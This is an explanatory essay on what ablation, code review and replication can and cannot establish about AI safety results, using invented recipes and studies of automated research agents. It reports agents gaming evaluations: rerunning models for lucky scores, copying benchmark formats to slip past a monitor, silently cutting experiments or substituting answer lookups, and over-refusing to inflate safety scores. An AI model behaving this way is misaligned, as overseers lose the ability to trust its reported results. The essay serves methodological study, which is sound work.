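# What ablation and replication show about a safety result, and what they leave open

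## Safety research that optimises a number, and how its results are checked

Much research on the safety of language models tries to improve a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. A researcher picks a fault, such as a model's tendency to help with harmful requests, and finds a benchmark that measures it. The researcher then trains the model in a new way, runs the benchmark again and reports the change. AI agents, which are language models that work through a task on their own by writing and running programs, now do this too. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two studies in which teams of Claude agents proposed training methods, tried them and built on whichever scored best.

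Once such a result is published, other people can check it by reading the code, removing part of the method to see whether the score falls back, or running the whole experiment again. A method that passes all these checks does raise the score, and will probably raise it for the next person who tries. The checks don't show whether the method makes the model safer, because the score is only a stand-in for safety.

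### Why agents get a number to aim at

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, have trouble telling whether they are making progress. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, an essay about investigating models for hidden faults, contrasts their work with branches of machine learning where everyone agrees which figure should improve. Designers of model architectures try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and engineers who make systems faster track throughput and latency. Alignment researchers have no such figure. According to the essay, this leaves junior people unsure what to work on, and others in the field defer to a handful of prominent researchers about which lines of work are succeeding.

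The essay's author concedes in a footnote that perplexity is not the real goal of architecture research either. The real goal is something like a design that learns rich representations efficiently, but researchers trust perplexity enough that treating it as the goal does little harm. One commenter rejected the whole ambition of optimising a number, arguing that great science brings new concepts that no existing measure can rank against the old ones, and that chasing numbers led machine learning to neglect explaining the systems it builds. The author replied that solving a problem nobody else can solve is good evidence of a real insight, and that attaching a number to the problem does not change that.

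The case for a numerical score is more practical with agents, which can get through hundreds of experiments only if no human has to grade them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the first of the two Anthropic studies, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose a problem they call "outcome-gradable". Their agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The score was the "performance gap recovered", which runs from 0, if the student does no better than its teacher, to 1, if it does as well as a student trained on the correct answers. Agent time cost about $22 an hour, and every well-specified problem that agents take over frees scarce human researchers for vaguer ones. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move to designing evaluations on which agents can improve their scores without overfitting, that is, without exploiting the quirks of one test.

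On a set of mathematics problems, Wen and colleagues' agents found that the most frequent answer was often the right one, so a method could score well while ignoring the weak teacher. The researchers kept the mathematics and coding sets out of the optimisation because of shortcuts like this. Even a score obtained without shortcuts on the remaining data falls short of the aim. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents the work as a contribution to scalable oversight, the problem of aligning models smarter than humans, but the experiment used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion.

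### The metric and the safety property

The safety property is what the research aims to improve, such as how rarely a deployed model deceives its users. The metric, or score, is the number a researcher computes from a test to judge whether the property has improved.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why alignment researchers in particular have to optimise a measure that differs from their goal. Someone who wants a more capable model can usually measure the capability directly. Alignment researchers would need to see whether a deployed model takes a misaligned action, and nobody can safely release a dangerous model to find out. They therefore optimise for proxies such as honesty tests or probes of a model's internal workings.

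Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, also separate "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from "fuzzy" ones, where reasonable experts may differ. Raising a benchmark score is about as crisp as a research task can be. It is a fuzzy task to decide whether the higher score reflects the property being measured, or whether the method has raised the score in a way that breaks its link to that property (an effect known as Goodhart's law). They expect humans to make this judgement in the early stages of automation, but do not think humans are reliably good at it. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful. It likens experimental alignment work to normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, though it concedes that such work is harder to judge than a task where a number simply goes up.

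A rise in the score is a genuine result if it comes from an improvement in the safety property. It is a loophole result if the rise is real and repeatable but the property has improved little or not at all. A loophole result can arise without fraud or a bug, because the method only has to act on some feature of the test that the safety property does not share.

### Audits and validity

An audit is a check of a reported result on the original metric. In a code review, the auditor reads the program to see whether it does what the write-up describes and whether it takes a forbidden shortcut, such as training on the test questions. In an ablation, the auditor removes or disables one component of the method, such as a loss term, a data source or a filtering step, and measures how the score changes. Researchers also run ablations before publication. Wen and colleagues report that their agents usually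 ran many during the search, which weeded out most components that did nothing. Replication means obtaining the result again, by rerunning the code, using new random seeds (the starting numbers that fix the chance elements of training) or writing a new implementation.

Social scientists have long distinguished internal validity from construct validity. Internal validity is how well a study supports the claim that the researcher's change caused the measured change. Construct validity, for a benchmark, is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended property.

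In *Internal Validity*, Trochim imagines a study that has internal validity but lacks construct validity. First-grade pupils use a new computerised tutoring program, and their mathematics improves. The individual attention of the adult tutor caused the improvement, and the software made no difference, so "computer math program" is the wrong label for the cause. A safety benchmark raises the same doubt about the outcome, because "harmful compliance" may be the wrong name for what changed even when the training did cause the score to change.

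### The August 2026 study of automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten alignment failures, one at a time. They chose failures like these because public benchmarks already existed, a shortage of human time was holding up progress, and they thought the work comparatively safe to hand over. On safety, they write in the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the other version, they refer more soberly to pre-specified benchmarks, which is better wording because a fallible human still chose the benchmark.

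| Failure | Behaviour that lowers the score | What the hidden benchmark changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up a true answer to agree with the user | New dataset, pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request in an adversarial wrapping | Unseen family of jailbreaks, different grader |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in data or tool output | The model acts as an agent with tools |
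| Power seeking | Covert or harmful acts for a needless advantage | Unseen games from the same benchmark |
| Deception | Asserting under pressure what the model knows is false | New incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Claims that the given source does not support | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | Two-person scenes, new occupations |
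| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | A regulation absent from the optimised set |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | Text-adventure choices between reward and ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

The models being treated were small open models with two to seven billion parameters. Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on a failure in parallel. Each agent read a shared literature survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, then proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. The cycle repeated for up to 48 hours, or until scores stopped rising.

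Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to optimise. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks and the model's starting scores, but saw no test questions. For every benchmark *b* the evaluator computed the headroom closed:

closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the agent trained it, the optimum is a perfect score of 1, and the headroom is the gap between them. On one hallucination benchmark the model started at 0.577, so a method that raised it to about 0.79 would have closed half the headroom. The agents' target was the geometric mean of the fractions of headroom closed (the *n*th root of the product of *n* fractions), which is zero if any benchmark stays at or below its baseline. For example, a method that closes 0.9, 0.6 and 0 of the headroom on three benchmarks has an arithmetic mean of 0.5 but a geometric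 mean of 0.

Chen and colleagues reason that improving scores on all the benchmarks at once requires a real change in behaviour. The jailbreak set, for example, disguises harmful requests with an adversarial suffix, a roleplay persona and a rewording. Their reasoning is reasonable as long as the benchmarks have different weaknesses, but a flaw common to all of them could let the mean score rise without such a change. To choose the benchmarks, they read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses per candidate, checked that the labels were correct and that the responses showed the target behaviour rather than a misunderstanding of the task, and required each benchmark to differ from the others used with it in domain, data source, scorer or format.

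A held-out test is one that played no part in developing or selecting the method. Chen and colleagues describe using one hidden benchmark for each failure, which had to probe the same mechanism as the optimised set with material from a different domain or with fresh scenarios. The agents' briefing included a note that such a test would follow, without naming it, and file permissions kept them from reading its data. Chen and colleagues then picked, from the leading methods, the one with the best hidden score to try on larger models and in Petri, a tool in which one AI model improvises multi-turn scenarios to draw out misbehaviour in another. The hidden benchmark was therefore a validation set for that choice, and Petri was the test because they didn't use it to select anything.

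Two automated monitors had to approve each proposal before its training run. The first read the code and checked that the training data was not distilled from the agent or any frontier model, that no larger model had generated data for it, and that the proposal used no benchmark data in any form. The second compared the code with the write-up and rejected the proposal if they differed materially. Together, these checks amounted to a code review carried out before the result was scored.

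The last safeguard was a capability check, because safety training can make a model less useful, for instance by making it refuse too often. The evaluator tested every trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 instruction-following prompts. It disqualified a method if the 95% confidence interval on any of these lay entirely below the original model's. With samples of that size, the check catches only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it therefore rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

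The best methods also beat the starting model on all ten hidden benchmarks. But in its summary of the study, Anthropic describes evaluations like Petri as "only proxies for real-world misalignment", and the results include no measure of how a deployed model treats its users.

### Recipes X and Y: an invented example

An invented example, figures included, can supply that column. Two training recipes, X and Y, each with one key component, aim to stop the same model from helping with harmful requests. The metric is harmful compliance, the share of prompts in a 500-prompt benchmark that the model helps with, so lower is better. The safety property is how rarely the model complies with harmful requests from real users.

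| Harmful compliance (invented figures) | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, before training | 40% | 40% |
| Benchmark, full recipe | 10% | 10% |
| Benchmark, key component removed | 37% | 37% |
| Benchmark, agreement of five seeds | within about 1 point | within about 1 point |
| Real requests, before training | 40% | 40% |
| Real requests, full recipe | 12% | 38% |
| Real requests, key component removed | 37% | 39% |

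The recipes perform differently on real requests because Y's component teaches the model to refuse the benchmark's phrasing. Real users word harmful requests differently, so the model still helps them. X's component works on harmful requests largely regardless of wording.

Suppose an auditor finds that the code for both recipes does what the write-ups describe. The audits can then use only the first four rows, which are identical for X and Y. Both recipes reduce the number of prompts the model helps with from 200 of the 500 to 50. This raises the refusal score from 0.60 to 0.90, which is 75% of the headroom. The key component accounts for 27 of the 30 points in each recipe, and that finding has good internal validity for both.

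On real requests, X closes 70% of the headroom and Y closes 5%. The component accounts for 25 points on those requests in X and 1 point in Y. X is a genuine result, while Y exploits a loophole in the benchmark, but an auditor who sees only the benchmark rows cannot tell which is which.

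## What code review and ablation establish

A code review can show whether a program follows its write-up, whether it keeps test questions out of training, and whether the scoring script computes the metric that the paper reports.

These checks are worth making because AI agents often depart from the plan without reporting it. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce published results in 30 long runs across 12 areas of machine learning. When an experiment was hard to run, an agent might quietly use less data or train for fewer steps. If a component failed to learn, the agent might replace it with a lookup function that already held the answers. The programs still ran to the end and printed plausible figures.

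Yu and colleagues built an auditing system that writes the original paper's components, datasets and metrics into a contract, then checks the agent's code against it. For example, if the graphics card runs out of memory, the agent is allowed to process fewer images at a time, but not to shrink the images from 256 pixels across to 64.

Reading the code also catches more than reading the paper alone. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (*The More You Automate, the Less You See*, 2025) examined two systems that do research and write it up on their own. They then had a language model judge whether a piece of research contained a methodological flaw. It was right 51% of the time from the finished paper, which is about chance if flawed and sound cases are equally common, and 74% of the time with the logs and the code.

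In both systems, the part that chose which experiments to report had access to the test scores. It favoured experiments that did well on the test even when their training or validation results were weak. Neither system trained on the test data, so an auditor who only looks for test questions in the training data would miss this selection.

Some shortcuts leave no trace in the code. In the August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues had a further monitor read the full record of each agent's work after the run, which led to 39 confirmed cheating attempts among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent had rerun the same model hoping that noise would give it a higher score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The earlier monitors had approved the code in these cases, and the reruns were visible only in the logs.

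A loophole in the data or the metric is harder to spot. Recipe Y, which taught the model to refuse the benchmark's phrasing, would pass a code review. A model could also learn that phrasing by accident, without training on a test question, if it trained on a public dataset whose harmful requests happened to be worded like the benchmark's. About 88% of the methods in the August study drew on public datasets.

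A metric can also be flawed even when the paper describes it accurately. Suppose a scoring script counts every reply that opens with an apology as a refusal, and the paper says so. A reviewer who compares the script with the paper will find that they match. The contract that Yu and colleagues use has the same limit. It takes its metric from the original paper, so an agent that faithfully reproduces a poor metric passes.

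### The ablation effect

Neuroscientists learned much of what they first knew about brain regions by observing what people could no longer do after damage to them. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) traces ablation studies in computer science back to this practice. Researchers who study training methods usually train the model again without the component. In interpretability, the study of how trained models work inside, the researcher switches off part of a finished network and does no retraining. Either way the ablation effect of a component *c* is

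effect(*c*) = score with *c* − score without *c*

with everything else held fixed. For a metric like harmful compliance, where lower is better, a useful component has a negative effect, so it is easier to speak of how many points compliance rises when the component goes.

Researchers need enough runs of each version to conclude that the component caused the difference, because training the same recipe with different random seeds gives different scores. If the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of *n* runs each has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). With a σ of 3 points, the standard error is 4.2 points for one run of each version, so a 4-point difference could easily be chance. With five runs of each, the standard error falls to 1.9 points.

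The researcher should also retune the method after removing the component. If they tuned the learning rate for the full method and then delete a loss term without retuning, they are comparing a tuned method with an untuned one. Part of the drop may come from the outdated settings, so the component's effect will tend to look too large.

Finally, the removal must have no side effects. Dropping a data source from a training recipe also makes the training set smaller, and it may shorten the training run or change the ratio of refusals to ordinary answers. The ablation then measures the combined effect of all these changes. Replacing the missing data with the same quantity of neutral text removes some of the ambiguity, though the choice of neutral text may also affect the result.

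Side effects are a particular problem when ablating parts of a trained network. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) studied GPT-2 small, an old and small language model with 144 attention heads, the units that carry information between words. The heads sit in layers of twelve, and a matrix mixes the outputs of the heads in each layer before passing them on. Huang audited a program that was meant to switch off one head by setting a slice of numbers to zero. It took a code review to find that the program zeroed the slice after the mixing, which removed a bit of every head in the layer. Huang wrote a corrected version that zeroed the slice before the mixing. On a word-copying task, the effects measured by the two versions had almost no correlation (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

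Even a correctly placed zero can mislead, because the rest of the network may never have received that value in training. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) separates the effect of losing a part's information from the disruption caused by the odd replacement value, which it calls spoofing. On standard language tasks, spoofing made up most of the effect that earlier ablation methods measured. The paper proposes replacing the part's output with the constant most consistent with the information from the other parts. Researchers also substitute an average value or the part's value on a different input, both of which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists alongside zeroing.

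Ablation can also make an important part of a network look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes self-repair in language models, in which other parts of the network compensate for the one removed.

The metric must also be able to register an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying examples right and none of the arithmetic ones. An ablation can't lower a score of zero, and near the top a model may become much less sure of its answers without getting any more of them wrong. Huang therefore measured the probability the model gave to the right answer, which can still change in both cases. A safety benchmark that scores each reply as a refusal or a failure has the same weakness once a model refuses nearly every prompt.

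After these repairs, Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on one half of the copying examples and measured their effects again on the other half. Their average effect was 0.412 (in units of log-probability), against 0.029 for heads picked at random, and none of 1,000 random sets of five matched it. This is a sound causal finding, but removing the same heads also hurt the model on arithmetic, so some of the measured effect may have been general damage. Huang could not establish that the heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. The evidence for a special role was weak in the main run (*p* = 0.078) and weaker in a larger rerun (*p* = 0.274).

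### Two components that cover for each other

Removing one component at a time, as in the definition above, can give badly misleading results when components overlap. Suppose an auditor tests all four combinations of a recipe's two components, A and B, on a benchmark of harmful requests. The figures are invented.

| Harmful compliance | B present | B removed |
|---|---|---|
| A present | 10% | 11% |
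| A removed | 11% | 38% |

Removing only component A or only component B raises compliance by one point, while removing both raises it by 28. Either component is enough by itself to prevent most of that rise, so removing just one doesn't reveal its effect. An auditor who tests only single removals would report that neither component does anything, because a one-point change is well within the noise of most experiments.

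A's effect is 1 point in the column with B present and 27 points in the column with B removed. The 26-point difference is the interaction between A and B, which measures their overlap.

One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which averages a component's effect over every order in which the components could be added. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, describes work that scores neurons this way to account for their interactions. In this example, A adds 1 point if it joins the recipe after B and 27 if it joins before B, so its Shapley value is 14. B's value is also 14, and the two add up to the full 28 points.

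The average hides how the components interact. Suppose instead that A and B only work together, so that compliance is 10% with both, 37% with either one missing and 38% with neither. A now lowers compliance by 27 points when B is present and by 1 point when it is absent, so its Shapley value is again 14. The earlier recipe could lose one component and hardly change, while this one would lose almost all its effect, but their Shapley values are identical. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor has to look at the four compliance scores.

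Testing every combination of two components takes only four versions, but the number doubles with each added component. A recipe with ten components needs 1,024 versions, compared with 11 for removing one component at a time, not counting repeats with new seeds. A modest precaution is to train one more version with all the components under test removed. In the first example, this would show that removing both components has an effect of 28 points, although removing either one alone has an effect of only 1 point.

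### What the agents lost when a method was off limits

Chen and colleagues ran a larger kind of ablation on sycophancy. Every method their agents proposed combined a training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve, with a set of training data. To find out which of the two was responsible for the gains, the researchers reran the whole search on the same two-billion-parameter model with some components prohibited. An automatic check rejected any proposal that used them.

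Two of the restricted searches allowed only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. In one, the agents could construct their own data, and in the other they had to use public data word for word. Another search kept the free choice of data and also allowed a KL term. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the agents used it to train the model towards the word probabilities of a teacher made from the model itself.

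| What the agents could use | Best overall score | Feedback benchmark | Social sycophancy benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, free data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with a KL term, free data | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Anything the main study allowed | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

All the figures are shares of headroom closed. Fine-tuning alone closed a fair amount of it on the feedback benchmark but almost none on the social one. The overall score is a geometric mean, so the near-zero social result pulls it down sharply.

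Allowing the KL term raised the best score by 14.2 points, and lifting the remaining restrictions added another 7.7. Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective mattered more than the data, though they present this as a case study of one failure in one model. The design gave the restricted teams ample opportunity to retune within their limits, since each proposed at least 150 methods. The team with unrestricted data and no KL term came last even though it proposed the most methods.

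Most of the final 7.7 points are credited to activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activations in a chosen direction. The winning method in the unrestricted search used steering to make a less sycophantic teacher, then trained the model towards that teacher. Crediting steering is plausible, but no search allowed steering while forbidding the KL term. The 14.2 points are therefore the effect of the KL term without steering, and the searches did not measure its effect with steering.

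Each condition also had only one search, and a companion experiment gives some idea of how much that matters. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the harness, the shared tools and information that the agents worked with, and again ran the sycophancy search once per condition. After 150 methods, the search had reached 23.3% with the full harness, 17.1% without the forum where agents read one another's results, and 20.7% without either internet access or the literature review. With a saved copy of the review but no internet access, it had reached 29.4%, so removing internet access appeared to help.

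Scores varied more across repeats of the same condition than between conditions. The paper therefore calls the ordering of conditions suggestive, which may still overstate the evidence. These runs do not provide enough evidence to justify either dropping the forum or keeping it.

The harness runs lend some support to the main conclusion of the other ablation. In all four, the agents could use any permitted objective, and every run reached at least 17%. The two searches restricted to plain fine-tuning never exceeded 6%. That gap looks too wide and consistent to be luck. The case for crediting steering is weaker, because the 18.7% reached without it falls within the range of the harness runs.

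These results all concern the score that the agents were optimising. Chen and colleagues did not rerun the hidden benchmark or the Petri audits for the restricted searches, and they write that the ablation "compares search ceilings rather than generalization". The best unrestricted method did beat the starting model on the hidden sycophancy benchmark, but we can't assume that the KL term and steering contributed to that improvement in the ratio of 14.2 to 7.7, because the two may carry over to new tests to very different degrees.

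The result of another run is a specific reason to want those tests for sycophancy. In that run, the agents could train only methods that a judge rated as surprising. The winning method beat the ordinary run's winner on the optimised score but did worse under Petri, where it was barely better than the untrained model.

### Pruning against the score

Agents also use ablation to decide what goes into a method. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that starts from published work and tries to improve on it. After settling on its best idea, the agent runs ablations on the components and removes those that contribute nothing. Nam and colleagues report that it beat the published result on 86 of 107 problems. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes an agent that instead uses ablation to find the block of code with the largest effect on the score, then works to improve that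 block. This procedure suits the agent's purpose because it is instructed to win a competition, where the goal is the score.

In safety research the score is only a stand-in, so a component's effect on it can have two parts:

effect on the score = effect through the safety property + effect through loopholes

The agent measures the left-hand side and keeps the component if the number is large enough. It has no access to the two terms on the right. Pruning removes components that contribute nothing, and Wen and colleagues were right to count that as a benefit of their agents' ablations. But a loophole that raises the score enough also passes this test.

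Pruning can also remove the part that works. Suppose that A in the earlier table makes the model recognise harmful requests in general, while B only teaches it the benchmark's phrasing. Removing either one worsens the benchmark result by 1 point. An agent that prefers a simpler recipe may drop A, keep B and report 11% on the benchmark, even though it has discarded nearly all of the benefit for real users. It could just as easily make the better choice and drop B, because its measurements don't distinguish between the two.

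Refusal is the best documented loophole in the August study. In one experiment, teams of agents each optimised a single jailbreak benchmark, and a separate check rejected methods that made the model refuse harmless requests too often. On the HarmBench benchmark, the rejected methods had closed 80.1% of the headroom and the accepted ones 28.6%. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless prompts, when the check required 58%. In an ablation measured by jailbreak score, whatever component caused those refusals would have looked effective.

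The same thing happened in a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, this time with Petri scoring the submissions. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.02 but failed the refusal check. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.61.

The check worked, and a research team that knows of a loophole should add a test for it. Chen and colleagues added this one in advance because they expected agents to find that refusing more was the easiest way to look safer, but such a check does not help against loopholes that nobody has thought of.

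Ablation itself can expose a suspected loophole if the researcher removes part of the input. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* mentions a study that masked the foreground of its images to check that a classifier wasn't predicting from the background. If the score had stayed high, the classifier would have been relying on the background. But the researcher has to identify the possible loophole first, and an agent that prunes components by their effect on the score isn't looking for loopholes.

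The choice of checks also affects which harmless-looking parts of a method survive. In the August study, 63% of the methods included something to keep the model close to its original behaviour, such as a penalty for drifting from it or some ordinary instruction data. These parts were meant to preserve general ability, which the safety benchmarks don't measure. An agent that pruned by the safety score alone would have little reason to keep them, and it might gain a point or two by deleting them.

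### The Donkey Kong transistor

Naming a component after the score it supports in an ablation can be very misleading. If removing a loss term makes a model fail an honesty test, people will soon call it the honesty term, even though it may do something else that the test depends on. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) demonstrates the problem on a machine whose workings engineers understand completely.

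In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Atari video game system, as a neuroscientist might study a brain. They disabled each of the simulated chip's 3,510 transistors in turn by forcing it to stay on, then tried to start three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They counted a game as lost if the system failed to draw its first frame.

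| Result of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

These ablations are very clean because the chip is deterministic, so there is no noise between runs, and the experimenters could reach every part. Each of 186 transistors is necessary for one of the three games but not for the other two. A typical lesion study would conclude that the chip has some transistors specific to Donkey Kong and others specific to Space Invaders.

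Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to small circuits that do things like add two binary digits, and no part of the chip is specific to Donkey Kong. One game happens to need a certain circuit to start, and the other two do not. A different set of games would give a different list. If Donkey Kong had been the only game tested, the 1,560 transistors that all three games need would also have counted as Donkey Kong transistors.

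When all the evidence for a component of a safety method comes from one set of benchmarks, an ablation shows that the score depends on the component, but not why. The component might make the model more honest, or it might shorten the model's answers in a way the grader prefers. Removing it would lower the score in either case.

The comparison is imperfect because the researcher who wrote a loss term knows exactly what it computes and usually had a reason for adding it, while a neuroscientist has to work out what a brain region does. But the researcher still may not know what the model learned from the term. A term that rewards holding to an answer under pressure could teach a model to stand by what it knows, or to contradict whoever it is talking to. In the August study, the best human proposal for reducing deception included examples where the user pushed the model towards the truth, because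 its author worried that the model would learn to contradict people reflexively.

Jonas and Kording think disabling transistors would have told them far more if they could have controlled exactly what code the processor ran, for instance by having it repeat a single arithmetic operation. If disabling a transistor then disrupted only addition, that transistor would be a good candidate for part of an adder. They could also have searched for adders directly if they had known that processors contain them. The extra information would come from a better-chosen task or a theory of how the machine works, and disabling the same transistors again while starting the same three games would provide neither.

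## What replication establishes

Jonas and Kording's simulated chip has no randomness, so anyone who repeats their experiment will get the same misleading list of "Donkey Kong transistors". A repeated safety experiment may give a different result, because the random seeds, the software or the programmer may have changed. Researchers call all of these repetitions "replication", although each kind tests something different.

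The US National Academies report *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found similarly inconsistent use of the two words across the sciences and chose a meaning for each. Reproducibility is getting consistent results from the same input data, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability is getting consistent results from separate studies of the same scientific question, each with its own data. The report also defines generalizability as how far results apply in other contexts or populations.

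Experiments on training methods can fit more than one of these definitions. A researcher who repeats a training recipe with new seeds uses the original code and data, but the new models are new observations of what the recipe does. A researcher who writes a new program from the published description usually still tests it on the original benchmark. The kinds of replication are therefore easier to compare by what each one holds fixed.

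| Kind of replication | Held fixed | Allowed to change | What a failure can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the same code | Program, data, seeds, benchmark | Machine and operator | Missing files, unreported settings, wrong figures |
| New seeds | Program, data, benchmark | Chance elements of training | A lucky run |
| Reimplementation from a description | Description, benchmark | Program, and every choice the description leaves open | A bug or unreported detail behind the gain |
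| A different measure | Recipe, and the claim about the safety property | Benchmark, grader or both | A score that does not stand for the property |

According to the National Academies, systematic attempts to rerun code in a variety of fields failed more than half the time, mainly because the original researchers had not supplied enough detail about their data, code and workflow. A successful rerun shows that the published program produces the published score, but it also repeats any unnoticed error in the program. For example, the program that Huang audited would have zeroed the wrong numbers on every rerun.

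### What averaging removes

New seeds deal with chance. The score from a single training run has three parts:

score = property + systematic error + noise

The score differs from the property because of systematic error, which is the same in every run, and noise, which varies between runs and averages out to zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* runs has a standard error of σ/√*n*. Averaging reduces the noise but does not change the property's value or the systematic error.

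Recipe Y, the invented recipe that teaches a model to refuse a benchmark's phrasing, reduced harmful compliance to 10% on the benchmark but only to 38% on real requests. Suppose its scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point. The standard error of the mean is then about 0.45 points after five seeds and 0.1 after a hundred. Running more seeds would make the benchmark figure more precise, but it would not narrow the 28-point gap between that figure and the one for real requests.

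A systematic error does no harm to a before-and-after comparison if it stays constant. Suppose a benchmark's prompts are so crude that every model's compliance comes out five points too low. The five points cancel when a researcher subtracts the score after training from the score before it. The trouble comes from training that changes the error:

change in score = change in property + change in systematic error + noise

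Both invented recipes lower benchmark compliance by 30 points. For X, 28 of those points are a change in the property and 2 are a change in the error, while for Y, 2 are a change in the property and 28 are a change in the error. An auditor who reruns either recipe with new seeds will find a drop of about 30 points every time.

A replication can average out only the noise from what it varies. The benchmark's 500 prompts are a sample of those its makers could have written. If the model complies with 10% of such prompts, this sampling gives the score a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or 1.3 points. More seeds can't reduce this error, because every seed uses the same prompts. Quoting the 0.1 points from a hundred seeds therefore overstates the precision, unless the claim is only about those 500 prompts. Using new prompts from the same source would average out this error too, but it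 would not affect Y's 28 points, because the new prompts would share the phrasing that Y has learned to refuse.

### Lucky runs

Replication is very good at exposing scores that someone picked for being high. In the August 2026 study, rerunning an unchanged model, which happened 26 times, was the only kind of cheating that worked. One rerun of an already effective method reached the top three of its leaderboard, but Chen and colleagues reported none of the flagged attempts as a winning method.

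The agent that described its reruns as a lottery also wrote that this "makes replication the rational move". It was rerunning the evaluation so that the leaderboard would keep its best score. An honest replicator would also evaluate the same model again, but would report all the scores or their average.

The gain from keeping the best score is easy to work out. If *J* independent scores have the same mean μ and a normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*, then

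expected best score = μ + *s* × *c*(*J*)

where *c*(*J*) is the average maximum of *J* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.65 for 150. If the author of recipe Y trained ten seeds and published the lowest compliance, the paper would give about 8.5% instead of 10%. A fresh run would come out at 10% on average. Replication would correct those 1.5 points, while Y's figure for real requests would still be 38%.

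This can happen without any cheating. The winning method for each failure in the August study was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of so many noisy scores biases the winner's score upwards. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of two points, the winner would look about 5.3 points better than it was. The real bias is probably smaller, because the methods differed in quality and one well ahead of the others can win without luck.

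The bias matters most in the comparison with human researchers. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience of safety research, covering seven of the ten failures, and trained each idea with three seeds. The agents' best method closed more of the headroom than the best human idea on all seven. The best human idea was also chosen as the highest scorer, but from about four ideas per failure. Retraining the agents' winners with new seeds, and counting only the new scores, would remove the part of their lead that came from luck. The comparison would still be unfair because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison.

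Rerunning the experiments with new seeds would not have exposed another kind of cheating in the same study. In ten of the 39 confirmed cases, an agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor. None of these methods reached a top three, but if one had worked, its score would have recurred with every seed.

### Writing the program again

A researcher who reimplements a method from its description has to decide independently every detail the description doesn't specify. If the score recurs, the description contains what is needed to produce it. Otherwise, the original gain may have come from a bug or from a detail missing from the description.

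This kind of replication can catch some loopholes even though it uses the same metric. Suppose the write-up for recipe Y specifies only training the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and the original program happened to use a public dataset whose requests resemble the benchmark's. A second programmer who picks a different dataset won't get compliance down to 10%. But replication will miss the loophole if the write-up names the dataset, or if both programmers choose the same popular one.

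AI agents may well make the same choices. In the August study, 98% of the sycophancy methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of the power-seeking methods used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Those agents shared a literature survey and a leaderboard, so some similarity was inevitable. Still, ten reimplementations by copies of one model are weaker evidence than ten by people working independently.

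The new program also needs checking. Yu and colleagues found that agents sometimes tested a method at a scale too small for its claimed advantage to appear, then concluded that the claim was false. An agent can also make the opposite error if it replaces a component with a function that looks up the answers, and so appears to replicate a method it never implemented.

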